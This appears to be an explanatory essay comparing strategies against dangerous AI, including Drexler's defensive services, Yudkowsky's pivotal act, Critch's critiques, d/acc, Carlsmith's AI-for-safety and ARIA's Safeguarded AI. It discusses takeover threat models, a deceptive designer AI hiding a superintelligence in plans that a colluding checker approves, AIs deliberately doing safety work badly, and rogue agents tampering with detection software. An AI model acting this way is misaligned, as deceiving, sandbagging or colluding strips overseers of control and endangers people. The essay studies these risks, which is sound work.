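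*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Drexler expects provably secure software to be one of the first major products of advanced AI, so hackers might lose their access years before anyone finished the defenses meant to replace deterrence.

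Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to delay a race for some years, until states can move to a more stable system that they can verify. This delay could give Drexler's late pivot more time. But the states would have to protect their data centers at about the same pace, because a state that moved ahead alone would seem to be preparing to dominate the others.

### Who would control the finished defenses

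Even if the leader shared its technology at first, it might change its mind once it had a security system that nobody could resist. The proposals differ on who would control the most powerful technology and what would restrain the country that had been ahead.

| Proposal | Who would be in control | What would restrain the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | An international authority | A treaty requiring it to give up its bombs in stages |
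| Amodei's entente | A coalition of democracies | Little from outside, because the coalition would keep its superiority |
| Drexler's late pivot | Each great power, for its own defenses | Inspections, and rivals with strong defenses |
| Threatened sabotage | Each state, for its own AI | Rivals that can disable its AI projects |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | Nobody, because no state would build a superintelligence | Inspections, and the fear of restarting a race |

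An international authority would need protection from its most powerful members. An earlier American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would have spread the authority's atomic plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the authority collapsed. But any host could seize the plants on its own territory, and Baruch estimated that it might then have a bomb within 12 months.

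A similar arrangement for AI could place the authority's data centers in several countries and require keys from all of them to run the most powerful services. Some writers have proposed that an international organization control most of the computing power for advanced AI, while its member states could shut down its work. This would make it hard for one country to take over, but a single hostile member could potentially switch off everyone's protection during an attack.

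Drexler's proposal avoids a single point of control by letting the great powers keep their autonomy. Each could check that the others' forces were defensive without having to take orders from another power. Smaller countries might be less secure, because many couldn't afford such defenses and would have to rely on a more powerful neighbor.

International inspections also wouldn't necessarily protect citizens from their own government. An inspector could confirm that a drone couldn't cross the border, but a president could still use it against protesters at home. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that a superintelligence would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. It argues that people are unlikely to work out such rules properly during a secret race, and it questions whether any democracy could effectively control so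 much power.

A country will probably be most willing to accept limits on the leader before it knows that it is ahead, because a government that thinks it might come second has a selfish reason to want rules that bind whoever comes first. The United States and China could discuss such rules in the talks they began in 2026, while each still has some reason to fear the other's success. If they wait until one of them has a commanding lead, that country will have the most to give up and will be the hardest to compel.

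## Comparison with the pivotal act

Rather than negotiate, a country or company with a commanding lead in AI could use that lead to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, whether they agreed or not. Eliezer Yudkowsky and some of his colleagues at MIRI think the world will probably need something like this, which they call a pivotal act.

### What counts as a pivotal act

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes a pivotal act as a large task that "prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world". His usual example is to have tiny machines, designed by an AI, burn all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be.

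Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines the term more broadly, as actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is strict so that people can't stretch it to cover any useful work. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't count, because neither would solve the alignment problem. Having an AI copy the brains of fifty researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times as fast would count, because they could spend centuries on alignment while everyone else's work barely advanced.

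Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are disastrous ones. Most new AI products are ordinary cards, and the dealing continues until an ace appears. A pivotal act would stop the dealing or change the remaining aces from mostly black to mostly red.

### Yudkowsky's argument

The case for a pivotal act has three premises:

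1. Soon after one developer can build an AGI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to.
2. Persuasion and law won't stop all of them, so somebody will build one without aligning it.
3. An unaligned AGI of that kind would kill everyone, and nobody would get a second try.

Yudkowsky concludes that the first developer must use its AGI to make it impossible for the others to build theirs.

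Yudkowsky guesses that five more developers would have AI capable of destroying the world within two years of the first. If the leading developers all agreed not to build it, weaker ones would eventually catch up, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere. The gap may be shorter than two years, since the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones in late 2026.

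Drexler mainly disputes the premise that an unaligned AGI would kill everyone, because he thinks a prepared world could contain it. Yudkowsky imagines an AGI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory supplier and persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins. These form a microscopic factory, whose products spread through the air and kill everyone within the same second. Defenders would have to stop this attack at the DNA order or soon afterwards, because they would have no time to respond once people started dying.

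### Why a weak AI would not be enough

The simplest solution would be a pivotal act that a limited, safe AI could perform. Yudkowsky calls this a "pivotal weak act" and says that none exists. If a weak AI could stop every other project, people could probably do so without it. People can't stop every other project, because their opponents are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The AI would therefore have to work out something that people couldn't.

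*AGI Ruin* argues that such an AI would be dangerous for several reasons. Skills carry over to other tasks, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Similarly, an AI that could design machines to burn GPUs could also design machines to kill people. Its developers couldn't train it on the real task, because training takes many attempts and the world would notice the first failed attempt to burn all GPUs. They also couldn't fully check its plan, because an AI whose plan they could completely foresee the effects of would be much weaker than people in that field.

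A sponge is safe without anyone looking after it, but it doesn't stop other developers from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky compares an AI that could stop them to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its operators keep it safe. He would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

### Where Drexler disagrees

In effect, Drexler denies that AI must be weak to be safe. The AI services he proposes would be bounded but far better than people at designing defenses. He also gives them an easier goal, keeping any AGI from taking over rather than preventing every AGI from being built.

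The two men therefore disagree about what bounded systems can safely design. Paul Christiano takes a position close to Drexler's in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects early powerful systems to handle large projects by combining skills they learned on smaller tasks with quick feedback, so they wouldn't need practice at saving the world. He also argues that in nearly every field of research, checking a result is much easier than producing it. For example, an engineer who couldn't design an interceptor can still test one by firing it at a target drone.

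That test works against honest mistakes but less well against a designer that wants to deceive, because an interceptor could pass every trial and still fail when it received a secret signal. Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example in which one untrustworthy AI designs a microscopic machine and another checks it. The designer hides a new superintelligence in the plans, and the checker approves them because the new superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker.

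Mathematical proof avoids this problem, and Arbital discusses an AI that can only prove theorems. People give it a theorem, a simple program checks its proof, and then they throw the proof away, so they learn only that the theorem is true. According to Arbital, this AI would be extremely restricted, but there is no obvious way to save the world with it. It could prove that a power station's software meets its specification, which would be safe and very useful. But that wouldn't be a pivotal weak act, because it wouldn't stop an engineered virus or keep anyone from building an AGI. Drexler's proposal needs many services like this, and most of their products are harder to check than a proof.

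The disagreement is also about what institutions will deploy. Yudkowsky thinks politicians would not accept any measure strong enough to work. Byrnes also doubts that anything short of extreme measures would work. Christiano replies that preferring a pivotal act to ordinary policy work would require extreme confidence about politics. He agrees that a strict policy on AI would be an unusual success, but thinks its chances are much better than the overall chances Yudkowsky gives humanity.

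In 2026, bounded AI systems found flaws in open-source software far faster than the maintainers fixed them. This evidence favors Drexler's view that bounded systems can do the design work, but it also favors Yudkowsky's view that people would be slow to deploy the results. A pivotal act appeals to people who expect such delays to continue, because the AI would do the deployment itself.

### One AI in control of the world

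Near the end of section 32, Drexler discusses a different plan, in which an extremely powerful AI agent takes control of the world and runs it according to human values. He sees three difficulties. It seems impossible to define human values in a way that people would generally accept, and equally impossible to build a system that people would trust to optimize the world. An attempt to take control, whether open or secret, would also likely provoke powerful actors into stopping it first.

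Yudkowsky largely agrees about values. He thinks an AI able to run the future as people would want is far out of reach on a first attempt. His pivotal act would need only an AI that did one enormous task, such as destroying computer chips, and let people correct it, though he considers that lethally hard as well. People could agree on which chips to destroy even if they disagreed about the meaning of life.

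Drexler's other two difficulties do apply to a pivotal act. Everyone outside the project would have to trust both the AI and its owners to stop after the task. Christiano points out that a laboratory with enough power to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order. Governments would correctly see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond.

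### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will. But he doesn't think it follows that the first developer should shut the others down by force.

He argues that merely planning a pivotal act causes harm. The developer would have to hire people willing to sabotage other companies, and outsiders would have little reason to cooperate with the developer. As the staff grew, they might stop trusting one another. If they eventually had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Rival developers who heard of the plan would fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and would take more risks to build powerful AI first.

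*Claim*, a post about how credible plans for a pivotal act may drive races, models this with two developers. Each counts a catastrophe as −1 and the present situation as 0, and prefers building a friendly AGI to having the other build one. Suppose a developer values its own success at 1. If it rushes, it will certainly be first, with a 70% chance that its AGI is friendly, so rushing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it is careful, its AGI has a 90% chance of being friendly, but half the time a rushing rival gets there first. Being careful is then worth

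0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.7u − 0.3)

where u is the value it puts on the rival's success. If the rival would share the benefits and u is 0.8, being careful is worth 0.53, and the developer takes its time. If it expects the rival to destroy its computers and u is −0.5, being careful is worth only about 0.08, and it rushes.

Critch would have the leading developer show its new capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. He thinks humanity should have ways of destroying computers in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet. But he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build those weapons.

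In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch separates the result from the way people reach it. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any computers that appear to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. If many states and companies each built and installed part of it, it would be a pivotal process. He considers a process safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would seem to be planning a takeover.

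### Replies to Critch

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vague. He asked who would run it, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. These are fair questions, although Critch had offered the system only as an illustration and admitted that it needed many more details. They also apply to Drexler's proposal.

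Other readers doubted that anyone could start such a process. One wrote that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan, and that people favor pivotal acts because they have concluded that they can't persuade the United Nations to act.

Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, objected that Critch had conflated two meanings of "safer". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators blocked tests they had not approved. This reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, an AGI project that carefully waited for many institutions to agree might do no harm itself but still leave the world exposed to a careless competitor. Bensinger would also accept milder acts than burning GPUs. In a reply to Critch, he suggested running thousands of very fast copies of the best thinkers, who could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally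 before anything dangerous happened.

Bensinger put the chance that a pivotal process saves the world at about 2% to 5%, and another participant gave planned pivotal acts the same range. Much of their disagreement comes from how likely they think disaster is without drastic action. A plan with a 40% chance of killing more than a billion people would meet Yudkowsky's standard. It makes sense to somebody who thinks such a disaster is 95% likely otherwise, but not to somebody who thinks it is 10% likely.

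### The two strategies side by side

| | Pivotal act | Drexler's prepared defense |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | One developer or state, with a very powerful AI | Many states and companies, with many AI services |
| Speed | Possibly days, once the AI is ready | Years, mostly for building and installing |
| Legitimacy | Little, unless people approve afterwards | Depends on laws, treaties and inspections |
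| What must be aligned | One AGI, on its first real attempt | No single AGI, but services must keep to their tasks and not collude |
| If it half succeeds | Rivals can continue and have reason to retaliate | Some places are safer, and an agent can use the others as bases |
| How it is likely to fail | The AI or its owners take over | The defenses come too late, miss an attack, or fall under a tyrant's control |

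Partial success is much less useful for a pivotal act than for a defense. Suppose an attacker destroyed 90% of the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips. The remaining two million, working together, could still complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about two weeks. To make the same run take ten months, the attacker would have to destroy about 99.5% of the chips. By then, every government that had lost its data centers would be looking for the attacker. A partial defense might also fail against a superintelligent agent, but secure software and clean air would still protect people from criminals and disease.

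The pivotal act has the advantage of speed. If Yudkowsky is right that the leader has two years or less, a defense that takes ten years to install won't be ready unless the defenders begin long before anyone has an AGI.

### A defensive network without consent

Some plans are harder to fit into either category. Suppose one country secretly installs Critch's immune system worldwide, with pulse weapons near every large data center, and intends to use them only against rogue AI.

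This would be a pivotal act, even if its purpose were defensive. Other governments would have a foreign weapon beside their computers and only its owner's word about when it would fire. An engineer who replied to Critch suggested that the pulse devices might amount to missiles with small warheads, and asked what would happen if the system located a rogue AI in China or Russia. Even a false alarm could then start a war. Another reader noted that the detection software would need frequent updates to recognize new kinds of AI, and that each update would give an intruder a chance to tamper with it. A rogue agent that altered the software could switch off its rivals' computers and spare its own.

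Milder protection can also cause trouble if nobody has agreed to it. In 2003, a computer worm called Welchia broke into Windows machines, deleted a harmful worm called Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. It produced so much traffic that it disrupted many of the networks it was supposed to help. A country that instead offered a proven operating system for free and let others inspect it would protect fewer computers at first, but would give nobody a reason to strike back.

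### A coalition that disables a data center

Now suppose forty countries have signed a treaty that limits AI training. Inspectors find a site with 10,000 undeclared chips in a member country, and its government refuses to close the site. The coalition cuts the site's power.

Cutting power to a host that breaks the rules is ordinary enforcement, because the host accepted those rules when it signed. Although this is a single forcible action, it isn't a pivotal act in Yudkowsky's sense, because it leaves every other project untouched. The coalition also doesn't need a superintelligence to cut a power line, so it has no dangerous AI to align.

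If the host had never signed, the same raid would be an attack on another country. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that people who control defensive AI have to obey the law, so their AI might not be allowed to stop a dangerous one. If the defensive AI broke the law to do so, the backlash could be so great that it would have to take over the world to continue. The coalition would therefore need legal authority before the emergency, perhaps from a treaty that covered nonmembers' projects, though nonmembers might not recognize it.

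Legal authority wouldn't make the AI any safer. If the coalition had to find and disable a thousand hidden sites in one night, before their owners could react, it might need an AI nearly as powerful as Yudkowsky's GPU burner, and the forty governments could lose control of that AI even if they had all voted for the operation.

### Whether worldwide defense is a pivotal act under another name

Whether Drexler's proposal counts as a pivotal act depends partly on the definition. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* suggests that most people learned the term from context and never read Arbital's entry. Critch uses the term for a change that one agent, institution or AI system brings about. By that standard, Drexler's proposal is a pivotal process. Arbital's definition depends on an event's effect on the distant future, and its entry lists a world government that closely monitored dangerous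 technology as a borderline case. A defense that permanently protected humanity from rogue agents would probably qualify. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* avoids the question by using the term "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defense takes. But it still assumes that developers must align an AI capable enough to be part of that system, a requirement Drexler hopes to avoid.

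The strategies differ in how they handle the dangerous AIs that Arbital compares to black aces in a deck. Burning all GPUs would stop AI development. Drexler would let it continue and try to make sure that a dangerous AI couldn't cause a catastrophe. His approach requires less force against developers, but the defenses have to work every time such an AI appears.

The difference would shrink if the defenders began to compel people. Suppose 190 countries accept inspections and three refuse. The defenders could track what those three import and strengthen their own borders, which would still be containment. If they instead judged the three too dangerous and used their AI-built forces to disarm them, they would be compelling three countries in the way a pivotal act compels everyone.

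## d/acc and other programs for defensive AI

Whoever ran a security force strong enough to stop every rogue agent could also use it to rule everyone else. In response to that fear, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a strategy that he named d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). "Acc" is short for acceleration, and "d" stands for several words, including defensive, decentralized and differential. He wants people to speed up protective technologies, especially ones that work without a powerful authority in charge.

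Buterin traces d/acc to differential technology development, which Drexler also took up, so the two strategies seem to have a common origin, though Buterin doesn't mention Drexler. They may also be linked indirectly through the Open Agency Architecture, which Buterin recommends. It splits an AI's planning, acting and observing into separate parts with human feedback between them, and closely resembles Drexler's open agencies.

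### Four kinds of defense

Buterin divides defenses into physical and informational ones. He sorts physical defenses by scale, and informational defenses by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. People can agree that somebody who empties a stranger's bank account is an attacker, but they often can't agree about somebody who posts a misleading chart.

| Kind of defense | Main threats | Some of Buterin's examples |
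|---|---|---|
| Physical | War, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, ways to live without distant suppliers |
| Biological | Pandemics | Clean air, cheap tests, open-source vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking | Safer operating systems, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Information | Manipulation, fraud | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

Drexler says little about defending against manipulation, although it could get an agent past the physical defenses he proposes. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, adds a correction to a post when users who normally disagree about politics find the correction helpful. But because it works on public posts, it wouldn't protect an official whom an agent was deceiving in private messages.

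### Defense without a center

Buterin thinks free societies do best where defense is easy, and his favorite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent with a weak central government. In his second essay, *d/acc* (2025), he argues that central authorities are often the source of danger. He writes that government-funded research may have started the COVID-19 pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

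Buterin would see Drexler's well-resourced security services as a danger even if they were impartial at first. He wants tools that keep people safe whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

Buterin has the better case where protection works locally. A school with clean air is safer whatever the government does, and nobody can use its air filters to oppress the pupils. Decentralization works less well when defenders have to combine what they know. If a rogue agent built drones in a hundred rented canneries, officials in each town would see only one apparently harmless tenant. Buterin proposes that people pool such information using cryptography, so that no central body holds it. In his story set in 2042, thousands of people do this during an outbreak with readings from devices such as pocket air testers. Pooling information could reveal the hundred canneries, but somebody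 would still need the authority to enter them and seize the motors.

Defenses without a center are also hard to pay for, because companies earn little from products that anyone may copy. Buterin has helped develop quadratic funding, in which a matching fund tops up small donations until a project has

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where each c is one person's gift. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, while one person's gift of $100 brings it only $100. Buterin accepts that this can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. That is a serious weakness for a defense program, since a flaw in such software can expose thousands of companies.

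Buterin is also less confident than Drexler that people with good tools could hold out against a superintelligence. In the 2023 essay, he expects somebody to build an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people, and he doubts that humans "using tools with their hands" could match it. In the long term, he proposes joining human brains to computers. Drexler would probably reply that people only have to choose the strategy in advance, because bounded services can handle the work that must be done quickly. Buterin doesn't consider that reply, which works only if the strategy they chose covers what the attacker does.

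### Liability and a pause button

Some AI safety researchers told Buterin that his defenses would take half a century, while superintelligence might be six years away. In the 2025 essay, he answered with two measures to slow dangerous AI.

Buterin would start with legal liability. Users would be responsible for harm because they decide what an AI does, and the companies that develop or sell it could share the responsibility because they can afford to pay. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. For example, an electricity company that had ignored a security patch for a year would have to pay for some of the damage. This would press owners to install patches sooner, which is one of the slowest steps in computer security. Buterin concedes that liability would do less to restrain armies. It would also do nothing after a successful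 takeover, because no court would be able to hear a lawsuit.

If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Each industrial AI chip would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could stop all of them or none. He likes this because no army could get an exemption.

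A 99% cut in computing power would leave the equivalent of about 200,000 leading AI chips, enough to finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about five months. But most of the remainder would be in laptops and other consumer devices, which are very hard to combine for such a run.

The pause would switch off the AI services of Drexler's defenders along with the rogue agent's computers. The defenders would need defenses that work without large data centers, such as proven software and interceptors with their own small computers. An exemption for security services would solve this, but armies would be the first to claim it. Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

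### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) focuses on what AI can do for safety before it becomes too dangerous. It describes two feedback loops. In one, AI helps people build more capable AI, which then helps even more. In the other, AI helps people make AI safer, which lets them safely use more capable AI for further safety work. If AI made capabilities research ten times as fast but safety research only twice as fast, safety could fall behind. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to stay ahead of the capability loop or slow it down.

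The sweet spot is the period when AI can greatly improve safety but, given the precautions people have taken, can't disempower humanity. By that definition, computer security had probably entered its sweet spot by April 2026, when Mythos Preview was finding thousands of flaws. Much of the benefit couldn't come until people had checked and installed the fixes.

Better defenses lengthen the sweet spot because they leave a rogue AI fewer ways to take over. Drexler hopes, in effect, to extend it all the way to superintelligent agents. Carlsmith isn't sure this is impossible, but he expects that people will eventually also have to control what such agents want, partly because overseeing superhuman strategies takes superhuman overseers. So he would first automate alignment research, which Drexler's plan doesn't require anyone to finish. Carlsmith compares his idea with pivotal acts and with d/acc,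 which he calls closely related but broader, but he doesn't discuss Drexler's proposal.

Carlsmith accepts that the sweet spot may not exist, or may pass too quickly to be useful. People might also fail to get good safety work out of the AI, either because they can't judge the work or because the AI deliberately does it badly. One reader of the essay worried that an AI could supply a subtly wrong theory of how AI minds work, and that nobody would notice. In a follow-up, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith adds the risk that companies won't devote enough time, computing power, money or staff to the work. He admits he has no clever answer to this last risk.

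If the world can slow AI down only briefly, the sweet spot is a good time to do it, because AI could then do a great deal of safety work during the pause. But Carlsmith understands why people distrust anyone who races toward dangerous AI and promises to stop just in time. He also thinks earlier attempts at restraint might make later ones easier. He discusses slowing down in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

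### Forethought's protective tools

Carlsmith mentions a forthcoming piece by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt with a very similar outlook. Forethought published it in March 2025 as *AI Tools for Existential Security*. It recommends speeding up the development of three kinds of AI tools: ones that help people see dangers coming, ones that help them cooperate, and ones for specific risks such as engineered viruses.

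Their case depends on how quickly AI is advancing. Suppose software that can disguise a toxin from DNA companies will arrive in June, and software that can recognize the disguise in August. If a team brings the second forward to May, the defense arrives first. When AI changes every month, a few weeks can decide which side gets a new ability first, even though no company could make a whole technology arrive decades early.

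Reversing the order isn't enough if DNA companies take six months to adopt the new software. Forethought therefore includes adoption among the things to speed up. A team could collect training examples and write tests before any AI model is good enough for the job, then persuade customers to get ready. It could also ask AI companies to set aside computing power for defensive research. The essay suggests that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be doing such work.

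Several of the cooperation tools would suit Drexler's plan well, including tools for structured transparency and AI arms inspectors that wouldn't leak secrets. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe their agenda as a form of differential technology development, or as an AI-only version of def/acc, a close relative of d/acc. They also warn that a small group could use better cooperation tools to seize power.

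### Safeguarded AI

The British government's research agency ARIA has tried to turn one part of this into working technology. Its £59 million program, *Safeguarded AI*, began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The program's first director, David Dalrymple, wanted AI to control systems such as power grids only when it could supply a mathematical guarantee.

Such a guarantee has three parts. The first is a mathematical model of the system, in this case the grid. The second is a specification, which might limit the chance of a blackout to one in a million per year. The third is a certificate, a mathematical proof that the AI's controls meet the specification. One kind of certificate uses a quantity that always falls after a disturbance until the grid is stable again, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. An AI could search for such a quantity. Finding one may be very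 hard, but a much simpler program can check it.

ARIA originally hoped to build international agreement that powerful AI should act only through such a "gatekeeper", but it has largely given up on getting this in time. In May 2026, the program's director, Ammann, set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She thought the agreement had become less likely and had turned to making society more resilient. ARIA also says that AI progress disproved its assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

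The program had set aside £18 million to train AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that he expected to reject every applicant. ARIA canceled the competition for the funding and moved the money to software tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

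By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA highlights a more modest result, from a team that interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and began working with companies to test AI tools. This is useful preparation, but it has not yet produced a guarantee that protects anyone.

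The program's ideas come from formal verification, not from Drexler's report. Its main precedent is HACMS, an American project that protected a helicopter from hackers. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA.

| Program | What it would build first | What it relies on in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's proposal | Provably secure software | Overwhelming defenses that rivals can verify |
| d/acc | Open tools of all four kinds, with no fixed order | Defenses that nobody controls, and closer links between people and AI |
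| AI for AI safety | Automated alignment research | AI systems that people can trust |
| Forethought's tools | Whatever a small speed-up would help most | Better decisions and cooperation |
| Safeguarded AI | Tools for writing and checking proofs | Software and machines with guarantees |

### When attack is much easier than defense

These programs are of little use against a weapon that has no practical defense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, 2025), a survey of governance scenarios from MIRI, discusses d/acc as a way to make the world safe if governments regulate AI only lightly. Barnett and Scher expect that dangerous AI would then reach terrorists. Since threats don't deter people who are willing to die, defenders would have to block every kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher doubt that anyone could do this, citing biological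 weapons, which look much easier to use than to stop.

If there were five such kinds of weapon, a 95% chance of defenders being ready for all five would require about a 99% chance of their being ready for each one, assuming the chances were independent.

Buterin's historical examples don't answer this. He points out that people cleaned up London's smog and began to repair the ozone layer, and concludes that new technology can fix the problems of the old if people make an effort. But those problems built up over decades and people survived to solve them, whereas people might not survive an engineered pandemic.

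Buterin's better answer is that he doesn't rely on defense alone, because he also proposes a pause button. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the ability to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and Buterin's button would be one way to build it. They disagree mainly about how long the halt should last. Buterin has in mind a year or two, while Barnett and Scher think it might have to last for decades.

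Carlsmith also needs less from defense than Drexler does, because Carlsmith's defenses have to hold only until people can trust the AI itself, while Drexler's have to hold for as long as anybody could build a hostile agent. Drexler's best response is again to keep attackers from getting what they need, such as synthetic DNA. Barnett and Scher themselves suggest monitoring DNA synthesis and using AI monitors whose memories people could wipe. But controlling materials would give up some of the decentralization that Buterin wants.

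### Whether defensive research speeds up AI

Defensive research could also bring dangerous AI closer. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that this risk depends on the tool. A program that helps diplomats negotiate would barely affect AI progress, and might slow it slightly by drawing talented people away. Automating one field of research could help automate others, which they would count as a drawback to weigh against the benefits. They still prefer speeding up good tools to slowing down bad ones, because anyone can start speeding up good tools without getting everyone else to agree.

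It is hard to say whether Safeguarded AI favors defense. Dalrymple said that AI companies were eager for difficult new training tasks and could use ARIA's free tools to make their models better at formal reasoning. He thought this would help ARIA too, since better models would make its tools more useful. A proof checker is also harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. But a model that reasons better about programs can probably also attack them better.

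The extra danger from ARIA's tools is probably small by now, because AI companies had their own reasons to teach models to write proofs, and by late 2026 those models were proving famous conjectures. Automated alignment research worries critics more, because understanding AI systems better can help people make them more capable as well as safer. Carlsmith raises this concern and adds that companies might use "AI for AI safety" as cover for reckless development. A simple test of this would be how much of its computing power a company gives to safety work.

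### What defenders have paid for

Safeguarded AI's £59 million comes to about £17 million (about $22 million) a year. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models through Project Glasswing and put $35 million into open-source security. Buterin describes the Balvi fund, which began with a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021 and has paid for work on clean air, cheap tests and vaccines, provided the results are open to everyone. The startup investor Entrepreneur First has run a program for defensive companies, and 80,000 Hours promoted that program in its interview with Buterin.

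Of these, Glasswing has the clearest results, with at least 129,000 verified flaws by July 2026.

In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent well over $300 billion on capital investments, much of it on data centers for AI. That is more than 10,000 times Safeguarded AI's yearly budget. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because those data centers also run email and online shops and the world already spends roughly $200 billion a year on ordinary computer security. But very little of that security money goes to the kind of advance preparation Drexler describes.

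Defenders could also use the same data centers. If the owners put 1% of that investment into defensive research, it would be more than $3 billion a year, over 100 times what Safeguarded AI spends. That would pay for many proofs and designs, but people would still have to replace the old controllers in the pumping stations and install filters in the schools.
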